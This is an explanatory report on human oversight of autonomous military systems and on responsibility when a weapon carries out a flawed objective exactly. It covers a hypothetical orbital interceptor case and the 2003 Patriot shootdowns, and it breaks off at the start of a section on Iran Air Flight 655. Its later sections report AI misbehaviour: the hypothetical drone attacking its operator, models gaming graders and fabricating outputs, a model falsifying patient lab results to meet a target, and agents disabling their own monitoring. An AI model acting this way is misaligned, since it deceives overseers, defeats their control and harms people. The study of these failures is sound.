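# Human oversight of autonomous military systems, and who is responsible when a system follows its objective to disaster

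## The chain of command, the machine and the kinds of responsibility

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades, mainly to shoot down missiles that arrive too fast for a human gunner. Public debate about these weapons usually concerns malfunctions, such as a sensor failing or software mistaking a school bus for a tank. But a weapon can also do exactly what its makers and commanders set it to do and still kill people none of them meant to kill. Human oversight refers to the ways people try to prevent this, whether by setting limits beforehand or by watching the weapon while it runs. When oversight fails, who is responsible for the deaths depends on how armed forces pass authority from one person to the next and on what "responsible" means.

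### How an order reaches a weapon

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a June order on artificial intelligence in national security, defines a chain of command as "the properly designated succession of individuals" through whom superiors exercise authority, direction and control "to accomplish a lawful objective". Every link is a person, so a computer can relay an order or act on one without becoming a link. The objective must also be lawful, which fits the rule in most armies that a soldier must refuse a plainly criminal order.

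In the United States, Congress established the top of the military chain of command in the U.S. Code's *Combatant commands*. The chain runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense and then to the commander of a combatant command, a headquarters that conducts operations in one part of the world or in one field, as US Space Command does in space. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, may pass messages along this chain but commands nobody in it. The combatant commander sets the rest of the chain and assigns functions to subordinates.

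An order becomes narrower as it passes down the chain of command. A president might order the defence of the country against missile attack. The Secretary gives the mission to a command, whose commander draws up a plan and rules of engagement, which set out when force may be used and against what. A subordinate commander decides the hours, units and area, and an operator at a console carries out the order. Accountability runs back up the same line, since the statute makes the combatant commander responsible to the President and the Secretary for the performance of the mission. A gun crew at the end of the chain can still ask whether the aircraft in its sights is hostile. When the last step is software, people must first turn the order into numbers and conditions, which nobody questions afterwards unless an engineer has built in a point where someone must.

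A second line of authority runs beside the first, through the armed services, which recruit, train and equip forces and manage the purchase of weapons. The combatant commands then use those forces and weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on command and control of the US military explains that forces not assigned to a combatant command answer through the civilian secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force. The two lines meet only at the Secretary of Defense. So the officer who accepted a weapon's design and the officer who switched it on may never have worked together, and each may know little about what the other assumed.

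### In, on and out of the loop

This section opens with the definition of an autonomous weapon system from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in US forces. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the standard view and find much the same idea in the work of the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch. A United Nations expert group agreed on similar wording for lethal systems in 2026, but some governments have defined the term far more narrowly. Britain's Ministry of Defence used to reserve the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", and could then declare that it had no autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood think the standard view is too broad, because it includes landmines and, on a literal reading, trained war dogs.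 But the breadth is useful for thinking about accidents, because a weapon needs only a sensor, a rule and a trigger to meet the definition, with no artificial intelligence.

Writers on the subject also sort weapons by where the human stands in relation to the "loop" of finding a target, deciding and firing.

In a human-in-the-loop system, a person must approve each engagement. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, is a deployed example. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the drone identifies a possible target and the operator then makes the final decision to attack or abort.

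With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. One example is the Phalanx gun, which US warships have carried since 1980 as their last defence against incoming missiles. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), the gun automatically searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and fires at targets, at up to 4,500 rounds a minute, then checks whether it has hit them. The crew chooses when to put it in automatic mode and can order it to hold fire.

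When humans are out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop an engagement once the system is active. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, finds enemy radar transmitters and dives on them. Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous under the American definition.

The American directive uses different terms. Its "semi-autonomous" weapons correspond roughly to those with a human in the loop, and it counts weapons with a human on the loop or out of the loop as autonomous. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on lethal autonomous weapons reserves "full autonomy" for weapons with a human out of the loop. Readers who move between such documents have to check which sense of autonomy each one uses.

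These categories describe how a weapon is operated more than the weapon itself. The Altius can carry out a whole attack alone, and Anduril has marketed it with the operator on the loop. The extra approval comes from design choices and operating procedure, which the user could change. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which arrangement was in force. After a 2021 UN report on Libya described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating fighters with no data link to an operator, some analysts concluded that the drones had chosen their own targets. The manufacturer disputes this. American doctrine is meanwhile moving toward less direct human control. An April 2026 revision, read by Bloomberg reporters and relayed in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them, although a Pentagon official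 insisted that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

### A hypothetical accident

In this hypothetical case, a state keeps a constellation of space-based interceptors, orbiting weapons designed to destroy missiles in the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, while the engines burn. During a period of tension, the commander activates the constellation with a programmed objective to destroy any rocket that rises from a listed region on an attack-like path, unless the launch matches an entry in a table of notified flights. A programmed objective is what a system is set to achieve, together with its constraints, thresholds and mission settings. An operator on the ground watches a display and can send a command to abort.

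A private company in another country launches a crewed rocket into orbit from inside the listed region. In its first minutes, such a rocket can climb much as a long-range missile does. The armed force has received the company's flight notice, but nobody has entered it in the table. The sensors correctly detect the rocket. The software correctly computes its path, determines that the path is within the limits for an attack, and finds no matching notice. An interceptor destroys the rocket, killing everyone aboard. Investigators later test every component and find that each one met its specification, the written statement of what the system must and must not do.

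No country has put such interceptors into service, according to The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО*, a Russian-language account of a Bloomberg report from December 2026. The United States is trying to do so. *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the US Space Force announced prototype contracts with 12 companies in April 2026 as part of the Golden Dome missile defence programme, and plans flight demonstrations for 2027. The hypothetical case does not describe that programme's actual design or rules.

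Under the US Department of Defense's definitions, the interceptors are autonomous rather than semi-autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, and a general class of target does not count as a specific group. Here the commander selected a general class, "any rocket from this region on this kind of path", and the system selected individual rockets within it. An operator could in principle abort, so the human was on the loop.

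This was faithful execution, meaning that the system did what its specification required. A malfunction is a departure from the specification, such as a damaged sensor reporting the wrong path. Engineers find malfunctions by comparing a system's behaviour with its specification, and here the two match. Omitting the notice was a human mistake. But somebody also decided that a single missing line should leave a crewed rocket looking like a target, and that decision is in the specification.

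Official definitions draw this line slightly differently. The Department of Defense defines "failure" to include a system's inability "to perform as intended or designed", and lists human error and unforeseen battlefield situations among the causes, along with malfunctions. The interceptors performed as designed but not as intended, so an investigator could reasonably call the event a failure in the directive's sense. It was plainly an "unintended engagement", the directive's term for force that strikes people or objects the commanders or operators did not mean to target. The White House definitions are more useful here because they separate reliability from controllability. Reliability means performing as required, without failure, under given conditions, and the constellation was reliable according to the investigators' findings. Controllability means the ability to monitor a system and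 take corrective action, and it is much less clear whether the constellation was controllable.

### The people involved

Many people had a hand in the accident before the rocket left the ground.

| Role | Usual work | Part in the hypothetical accident |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | Turns the specification into code | Coded the test for an attack-like path, without error |
| Programme manager | Runs the project for the government: budget, schedule, requirements | Accepted a specification with no safeguard against a missing notice |
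| Contractor | Company that builds and sells the system | Delivered equipment that passed every test |
| Approving official | Senior official who permits development or use | Signed the approval on the strength of those tests |
| Commander | Sets the mission and its limits, and orders activation | Listed the region and activated the constellation |
| Operator | Runs the system from a console | Could abort, and did not |
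| Operating organisation | Armed force or agency that fields and runs the system | Received the flight notice and never entered it |
| State | Country on whose behalf the force acts | Put the constellation in orbit and kept it there |

The case leaves open why nobody entered the notice. A clerk may have forgotten, which would point to individual carelessness, or no procedure may have made it anyone's job, which would point higher up, to whoever wrote the procedures.

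Real programmes involve more people than the table lists. The Insider reports that in the American competition, companies compete separately to supply the software that will control the network of interceptors, so one firm may write the decision rules and another build the weapon. In practice, "the programmer" is several teams, and AI may write some of their code. Pentagon guidance that took effect in September 2026 holds developers fully accountable for the security, functionality and integrity of code they generate or modify with AI, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The programmer of the interceptors could satisfy that rule completely, because the code worked.

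### Five kinds of responsibility

"Accountable" in that guidance has a limited meaning, and much confusion about autonomous weapons comes from letting one word cover several relations.

Responsibility can mean the duties a person has because of the post they hold. These duties exist before anything goes wrong, and a person can lose the post over an outcome that was hardly their fault. The developers' accountability for their code is of this kind. So is the accountability of commanders and agency heads, who the White House says "remain responsible and accountable" for meeting civil-liberties obligations when their people use AI.

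Moral blame is a judgement that a person acted badly and could fairly have been expected to act otherwise. It usually depends on what the person knew, or should have known, and on how much control they had. It does not require a court or contract, and a person may deserve blame for something legal.

Criminal guilt is narrower. A court must find that the accused committed an offence that the law had already defined, normally with a guilty state of mind such as intent or recklessness, though negligence is enough for some offences. Guilt leads to punishment, which falls mainly on individuals.

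Liability to pay is an obligation to compensate for a loss. It often depends on fault, but the law can impose it without fault. Organisations are commonly liable because they employed the person at fault or ran the dangerous activity.

State responsibility arises under international law when a state breaches an obligation it owes to other states. The conduct of a state's armed forces counts as its own. The state must stop the breach and repair the harm, even if no individual is guilty of a crime.

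An ordinary road accident shows how different kinds of responsibility can fall on different parties. An army lorry on exercise takes a wrong turn, crosses an unmarked border without permission, and kills a pedestrian in the neighbouring country when its brakes fail. The unit's transport officer had a duty to keep its vehicles roadworthy and had done everything the manual required. A mechanic had signed for a brake inspection he never made, and a court convicts him. A civilian friend of the mechanic knew about the false signature and said nothing. She broke no law, but the dead man's family still blame her. The army pays the family compensation, and the neighbouring government complains to the army's state about the border crossing. The mechanic is not excused because the transport officer is cleared, and his conviction does not resolve the dispute between the two governments.

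The interceptor case involves no false signature. The first question it raises is whether a supervisor could have stopped the accident. The operator had an abort command but very little time, and the display drew on the same incomplete table as the weapon, so a correct reading of the screen pointed to an attack. The second question is who is responsible, in each of the five senses, when the programmer, the contractor and the approving official can all produce documents showing that they did what their jobs required. Some philosophers suspect that nobody may be morally to blame, and call this a responsibility gap. Even then, the dead crew's families would still have a legal claim, and the crew's government could still protest.

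## How an objective carried out exactly can end in disaster

The interceptor that destroyed the crewed rocket applied its rule correctly, but no minister, general or engineer had decided that crewed rockets should be targets. Different people had produced the rule in several steps, turning a broad political aim into conditions a machine could check. Each step left something out, usually for a sensible reason.

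### From a political aim to a shot

The table follows the hypothetical case from the government's aim down to the action.

| Step | Who decides | Result in the hypothetical case | What drops out | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political aim | Head of government | Protect the country from missiles without provoking a war | How much danger to foreigners is acceptable | Legislators, diplomats |
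| Military requirement | Planners in the armed force | Destroy missiles from the region in the boost phase | The wish not to provoke a war | Military lawyers, foreign ministry |
| Specification | Programme manager and contractor | Attack any rocket on an attack-like path unless a notified flight matches | The reason for having notices at all | Safety engineers, launch companies |
| Code or training signal | Programmers | Limits on speed, height and direction, plus a table lookup | The difference between an attack and unfinished paperwork | Code reviewers |
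| Mission settings | Commander | The listed region, the hours, the table as it stands that day | What else flies from the region | Staff who handle flight notices |
| Action | Software, unless the operator aborts | An interceptor heads for the rocket | The last chance to ask what the rocket is | The operator, briefly |

Armies guard against some of these losses by telling human subordinates the purpose of an order. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a proposal for directing military robots, draws on Australian doctrine, which defines the commander's intent as a "clear and concise expression of the operation's purpose, method and end state". Orders then follow the principle of "what not how". A lieutenant told to attack a bridge because the enemy's fuel crosses it can leave it alone once the fuel goes by rail. The interceptor's software has only the conditions for firing, so it fires whenever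 they are met, even if firing no longer serves the purpose behind them.

Objectives narrow a great deal when people turn them into measurements, even when they take great care. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), a test framework funded by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, starts from five principles for military AI, including that a system should be "reliable" and "governable". It breaks these down into 43 attributes, 121 behaviours and finally 135 quantities that a computer can measure. In one example, a drone passes a vehicle-recognition test if it detects the vehicle with a confidence of at least 0.35 in half of the camera frames where the vehicle is in view. Somebody chose both thresholds, but a commander who hears that the drone is "reliable" will probably never see them.

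Engineers separate verification, which checks a product against its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification serves the need. A code reviewer does verification, and in the interceptor case could honestly have approved every line. Validation would have required someone who understood both the weapon and the region's launch industry and had the authority to delay the purchase. In a real programme, the document to validate may not exist yet. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support the Golden Dome programme but report that its awards so far are for interceptors, satellites and launches, and that none covers the rule connecting a sensor to a shot. Classified contracts might cover it, though the companies in their account are still waiting for a requirement.

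### A score in place of the aim

Sensors cannot measure hostile intent, so designers pick something measurable that usually goes with it. In the interceptor case they used the rocket's path, which works for missiles but wrongly classes a crewed rocket as hostile if it climbs the same way.

The problem is familiar from reinforcement learning, a training method in which software tries out actions and a numerical reward strengthens those that score well. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone rewarded for coverage, which hovers near its users while its battery drains to a dangerous level. The book also cites a formal definition that Skalse and colleagues published in 2022, under which a reward is "hackable" if one way of behaving scores higher than another but is worse by the measure the designers care about. According to the textbook, most practical rewards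 are hackable to some degree. More training then makes matters worse, because it pushes the software towards the behaviour with the higher score.

This failure can also occur without training. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) simulates perimeter defence, with language models commanding a team of defending drones. A low-cost model sent a defender after a civilian camera drone because the drone was 18.1 seconds from the perimeter and the defender could reach it in 13.3. The model had used time to breach as its measure of threat. A stronger model, given the same contact, identified it as a civilian camera drone and advised against using a defender on it. These are single published examples, so they do not show how often either model errs.

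The best-known story of a military AI pursuing a proxy for its real goal describes an event that never happened. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London about a simulated drone that had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final go or no-go. IoT World Today's *AI Drone May ‘Kill’ Its Human Operator to Accomplish Mission* reports that the drone got points for destroying sites. In the summit summary quoted by Willison (2023), the AI treated the human's refusals as interference with its mission and attacked the operator.

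The story spread as news of a real test. On 2 June the society added a correction, reproduced in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, which said that Hamilton had misspoken and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* reports that Hamilton said, "We've never run that experiment," but still called the outcome plausible.

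The thought experiment illustrates how a scoring rule can reward a drone for attacking its own operator. If the drone earns points only by destroying sites, it misses points whenever the operator refuses a strike, and the score gives no weight to the operator's life. This depends on where the designers put the veto, because if the specification had forbidden any attack without approval, attacking the operator would have plainly violated it. The drone would also need some way to represent its operator as an obstacle, which most missile-hunting software lacks. The story involved no actual drone, code or test run, so it cannot show that any system would behave this way, let alone how often.

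### The exception nobody wrote

An objective can measure the right thing and still lack a limit it needs. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects cases of AI systems that succeeded by unintended routes. It separates flawed scores from "insufficiently constrained" surroundings, where the goal is reasonable but an omission leaves a way around it. The boundary between the two is fuzzy, but designers have to replace a flawed score, whereas they can add a missing limit once somebody has thought of it.

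The interceptors' specification makes an exception for notified flights, but not for crewed vehicles or for flights missing from the table because nobody updated it. Holding fire for every rocket without an entry would not work, because attackers do not file flight notices either and the constellation would never fire. A workable exception needs positive signs that a launch is civilian, such as a known commercial pad or a public countdown, but an enemy could try to fake those signs. Whoever wrote the specification may therefore have left the exception out deliberately, with deception in mind rather than clerical error.

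Diller and colleagues found a missing limit of this kind in a simulated military drone. The drone searched an area for targets such as a mobile radar and marked them, in 215 configurations that varied factors such as the number of civilians and how near they stood. It classified objects well and usually accomplished its mission, but it did poorly at holding back from marking targets close to bystanders, even in the easy configurations. The paper lists three conditions for engaging a target: sufficient detection confidence, several sightings from different angles, and consistent labels from frame to frame. None of these conditions concerns bystanders, which would explain why the drone could recognise civilians and still mark targets near them. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely. They tested one simple search algorithm in a simulator, so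 their result is weak evidence about military drones in general.

### A specification older than its surroundings

Suppose the interceptors' specification was written when the only launches from the listed region were missiles, which the local army fired a few times a year. The limits on the path were then enough to identify attacks, because nothing else was launched there. Five years later, a company opens a commercial launch pad in the region. The code hasn't changed, and the tests that engineers rerun after every update still pass because they are as old as the specification and predate the launch pad.

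Freezing a specification is normal practice because a contractor cannot price, build or test something whose requirements change every month. But the people who would see the world changing, such as launch regulators and insurers, do not read weapon specifications, and secrecy rules may prevent the people who do read them from asking those who would know. Adversaries can also cause changes deliberately. Gopalaswamy and Dant describe an adversary who has learned what makes the defence shift towards automatic operation. Such an adversary could create the conditions in which the system makes its worst mistakes.

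### What a threshold costs

Software that sorts rockets into attacks and civilian launches typically computes how closely a track resembles an attack and engages if the score is above some threshold. Lowering the threshold means missing fewer attacks but destroying more civilian rockets. Both kinds of error have killed people. US Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, and in January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at the Tower 22 base in Jordan. Gopalaswamy and Dant note that it arrived as a friendly drone was returning and that nobody fired an interceptor.

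A very accurate system can still be wrong most of the times it fires. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 300 civilian rockets a year fly where the constellation can reach them, and that it mistakes 1 in 10,000 of them for an attack, exactly the rate its specification allows. The expected number of wrong engagements is then 300 × 1/10,000 = 0.03 a year. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 100, that the constellation always detects one, and that each attack counts as a single engagement. The expected number of real engagements is then 0.01 a year, so they make up 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03), or one in four, of all engagements.

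A wrong engagement every 33 years or so may sound tolerable. Over a service life of 20 years, though, the chance of at least one is about 45%. The share of engagements that are real depends heavily on things outside the software:

| Assumptions | Wrong engagements expected | Real engagements expected | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case, one year | 0.03 | 0.01 | 25% |
| Civilian launches triple to 900 a year | 0.09 | 0.01 | 10% |
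| Misclassification falls to 1 in 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 77% |
| Active only for one crisis month (25 launches) with a 1 in 10 chance of attack | 0.0025 | 0.1 | 98% |

When launches triple, the system is as accurate as before but its record gets worse, which shows the effect of a frozen specification. The crisis month shows how much depends on when a commander switches the constellation on and how the commander reads the crisis. If the true chance of attack that month is 1 in 1,000, the share of engagements that are real falls from 98% to 29%. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, has said that its command system can keep a human in the loop for everything in peacetime and automate more as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant compare this to a slider and ask who decides that the threat has accelerated.

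The table leaves out the attacks that a stricter threshold could miss. Suppose the threshold that errs once in 100,000 launches also misses one attack in five. Each year it would prevent 0.027 wrong engagements and let through 0.002 attacks. Whether that is better overall depends on how many people a missile would kill, and on whether destroying another country's astronauts might start the war the government wanted to avoid. These are political questions, but in practice the answer may reach the system as a number in a specification that no politician reads.

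There are two further reasons to distrust the figure of 1 in 10,000. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than that, testers would need about 30,000 civilian launches without a mistake, which would take a century at 300 launches a year. They will therefore have to use simulated launches, which include only the rockets that somebody thought to put in. The figure is also an average, and the risk for a particular launch can be much higher. In the hypothetical case, once the crewed rocket's notice was missing from the table, its path made an attack certain unless the operator stopped it.

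### How current AI models treat their instructions

The interceptors follow fixed rules, but large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, accept objectives in ordinary language. Armed forces want to use them for planning and for directing other machines. In principle, such a model could infer an exception that its instructions left out. Researchers have begun to test whether models do this or follow an objective literally even when that defeats its intent.

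*A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct military test, a small simulation of a checkpoint with four gates guarded by drones and ground robots. Four small open models each received the same ten commands. One command was to send all assets to the east gate immediately, although a standing rule required at least one asset at every gate. Some models moved several machines east and left other gates uncovered. The smallest model, Gemma-2B, completed all ten missions without breaking a rule. Because the test included only one command of this type and used models far weaker than the best of late 2026, it cannot show how often models fail this way.

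*WARBENCH* (2026) is a broader study that tests compliance with the laws of war in 136 military scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 92.0% of cases and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B in 31.0%. Most violations again involved a missing exception, because the model failed to spot a constraint that the situation implied. Larger models spot these constraints more often, but Claude Opus 4.6's failure rate of 8% would be very high for a weapon.

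Other war simulations get more attention but bear less on this question. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated conflicts with three older models, which chose to strike at least one civilian target in 16.7% to 66.7% of runs, depending on the model. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that in 21 nuclear crises simulated by a researcher named Payne, the use of nuclear weapons was nearly universal and the models never chose any of the eight de-escalation options. Both studies measure how unlawful or violent the choices were, but not why the models made them. A model could choose violence because it takes its goal too literally, or because it has absorbed a great deal of writing about war. League and Dawson (2026), who ran their own wargame with AI players, conclude in *Where Does AI Escalation Come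 From?* that nobody yet knows.

Studies of civilian tasks better isolate the conflict between an objective's wording and its intent. For *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which an unintended action earns a high score. In one, a model has to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty, and the checking program tests only the answer's format. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the checking program and then made up a summary of an article that did not exist. The researchers also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and found that the training raised the rate of such behaviour by 32% to 170%. Explicitly telling models not to use a particular trick lowered the rate for nearly all of them but did not eliminate the behaviour, and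 the researchers point out that outside a laboratory nobody could list every trick in advance. Most of the models they tested date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave 12 models 40 tasks in which a performance target conflicted with an ethical, legal or safety rule. In one task, a model had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. One model rewrote the laboratory results of 25 other patients. Violation rates in the updated benchmark ranged from zero in 80 runs for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and most models broke rules in at least a quarter of runs. Each task had two wordings, one that ordered the model to reach the target and one that only gave it an incentive to. Grok broke rules more often when ordered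 (69.2% against 56.4%), but GPT-5.5 did so slightly less often (17.5% against 25.0%), so direct orders don't fully explain the violations.

Unlike the interceptors, which broke no rule, these models disobeyed their instructions by breaking explicit rules to reach the target. This is still a concern for commanders, because writing down the missing exception would not have guaranteed that every one of these models respected it.

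In the newest results, AI models seem to handle explicit dangers better than unstated needs. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 240 teamwork tasks, and scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone. When a teammate pressed for an unsafe shortcut, the five flagship models scored between 93 and 98 out of 100. They scored between 54 and 87 when the team needed something that was nobody's job and nobody asked the model to act. An unentered flight notice could easily be a need of this second kind.

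### Systems that interpret their orders

An investigator can check whether the interceptors did what they were told by comparing their decisions with the specification. That check is much harder for an agent built on a language model. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) imagines a commander ordering such an agent to "maintain air superiority over sector 7". The commander would specify nothing else, so the agent would devise its own sub-goals for surveillance, identifying threats and intercepting them, and reorder these when a new radar track appeared.

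It is unclear how far armed forces have got with such agents, but the Pentagon wants them. Davidovic notes that its Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize in January 2026 for tools that let people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language. The risk is already known from civilian software. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an ABC News text carried by The Pulse of NH, relays OpenAI's account of agents that read routine instructions as broader permission than anyone intended.

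Human subordinates interpret orders too, and military doctrine encourages them to. But a lieutenant has usually trained with the commander, can ask what an order means, and answers personally for misreading it. An agent can also ask, but the commander hears only the doubts that the agent recognises and considers serious enough to raise. Davidovic concludes that human judgement has no real effect on the parts of a lethal operation that such agents handle, and that armed forces cannot justify using them there for the foreseeable future.

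That conclusion gives too little weight to accidents like the interceptor case, which happened because the system could not interpret anything. An agent able to read a news report about the crewed launch might have held fire, as the stronger model in the perimeter simulation spared the camera drones. But an agent free to interpret what it reads could also dismiss a valid flight notice as a deception.

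Faithful execution therefore demands more of a system that interprets its orders. In the checkpoint test, a model that kept one machine at each gate passed even though it disobeyed the words of the order. An investigator has to compare the agent's action with its reading of the order, which is possible if the logs record that reading, and then compare the reading with what the commander meant. The second comparison needs evidence from before the event, such as a written statement of purpose or a plan that the commander confirmed. Without it, the contractor can argue that the agent followed a reasonable reading of the order, the commander can reply that nobody ordered the attack, and the investigator may be unable to fault either.

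## Real disasters and who was held to account

Armed forces have already investigated deaths in which a machine worked much as its makers intended. American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In 1988 a US cruiser destroyed an Iranian airliner that its own radar had tracked correctly. In February 2026 American missiles hit a school in Minab in southern Iran that was still on a target list as a military site. People had more say in these attacks than in the interceptor case, but the attacks have much in common with it, including a rule that was too broad and a record that nobody had updated.

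### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system of radars and missile launchers. In Iraq its main task was to destroy ballistic missiles, but crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. The computer classified a target as an anti-radiation missile by its flight profile and other features, including the lack of a reply to coded identification friend or foe (IFF) signals, which friendly aircraft answer with a transponder. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises an RAF Board of Inquiry, the criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

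On the night of 22 March 2003, an RAF Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As it began to descend, its flight profile met the criteria that a US Patriot battery used to identify anti-radiation missiles. The battery's equipment sent an identification signal and got no reply, and the battery crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

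The Tornado carried a transponder, but the board concluded that its encrypted mode, Mode 4, had a fault. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The ground crew had tested the transponder before take-off, and the navigator had checked his switches at the right times. The RAF had a procedure for returning without a working transponder, but the airmen could follow it only if they knew theirs had failed. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board thought this made the accident more likely, although a complete power failure would presumably have disabled Mode 1 too.

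The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The US Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with a focus on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio relay and could not see the wider air picture. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked apart from its headquarters, not that the software fired by itself. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's path changed.

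This is the closest real parallel to the interceptor case. The computer applied its rule to an aircraft that fitted it, and the missing transponder reply corresponds to the missing flight notice. The one machine that malfunctioned was aboard the victim's aircraft, and the Patriot's designers and commanders could have expected some transponders to fail in a long air campaign.

The second shootdown is harder to classify. On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down an F/A-18 returning to its carrier, killing the US Navy pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. Two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi ballistic missile, and each other's reports made them "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. The matching reports were not strong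 evidence, because all three posts were using Patriot equipment and were likely to make the same mistakes. The command centre ordered the launch. Central Command's summary did not explain why anyone had mistaken an aircraft for a much faster missile, so outsiders cannot tell whether the system followed its specification or malfunctioned.

Riggs (2004) offers part of an explanation in *Blue On Blue*. He was a television reporter who had travelled with the battalion, but he had left the battery before the shootdown and relied on unnamed sources for the event itself. In Kuwait, he had seen Patriot screens show friendly aircraft as enemy missiles and display missiles that did not exist. An internal Army report found that a battery in Jordan had seen false tracks before the invasion and that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. On the night White died, an officer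 ordered the launchers into operating status, which began an automated launch sequence. The crew could have checked flight data to see whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the Patriots launched before they did so. A battery about 100 miles to the south then received orders to launch at White's wingman. Its crew had more time, examined the flight data and held fire.

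The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It found that Mode 4 identification had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and that air defence systems shared too little information for crews to know what was around them. It also criticised the Army's operating protocol for Patriot, which was largely automatic. That would suit a heavy missile attack, but over 30 days the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The board recommended giving operators more control over the system's main actions, and changing the software, displays and training to allow this.

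Those numbers show the same effect as the interceptor calculation. Patriot wrongly engaged two aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, which is half the error rate assumed for the constellation. Yet by the board's account, two of the 11 aircraft and missiles that Patriot engaged were friendly. The comparison is rough because many sorties never came within a battery's range. The board still counted Patriot's missile defence as a substantial success, since none of the nine Iraqi missiles caused damage or casualties.

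Neither inquiry led to punishment. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado and that nobody faced charges or discipline. A Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post the same about the F/A-18 shootdown. Investigators in the F/A-18 case did find that soldiers broke the rules for putting launchers into firing status, according to a repost of NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The public summary left out who broke them and whether it mattered.

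The two countries explained the Tornado's loss differently. The American news release attributed the misidentification to the failed British transponder. The RAF board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the American battery: its classification criteria, rules of engagement, doctrine and training, isolated operation, and IFF procedures. Caplin (2004), the British defence minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said "no single cause was to blame". The board had no authority over Patriot's software and could only recommend that British liaison officers follow up on what the Americans did.

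### Iran Air Flight 655

The cruiser USS Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers, displays and missiles. On 3 July 1988, in the Persian Gulf, Aegis was used to track ships and aircraft and to launch missiles on the crew's orders. It could not tell one type of aircraft from another. Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) that identification was "still a matter for human judgment".

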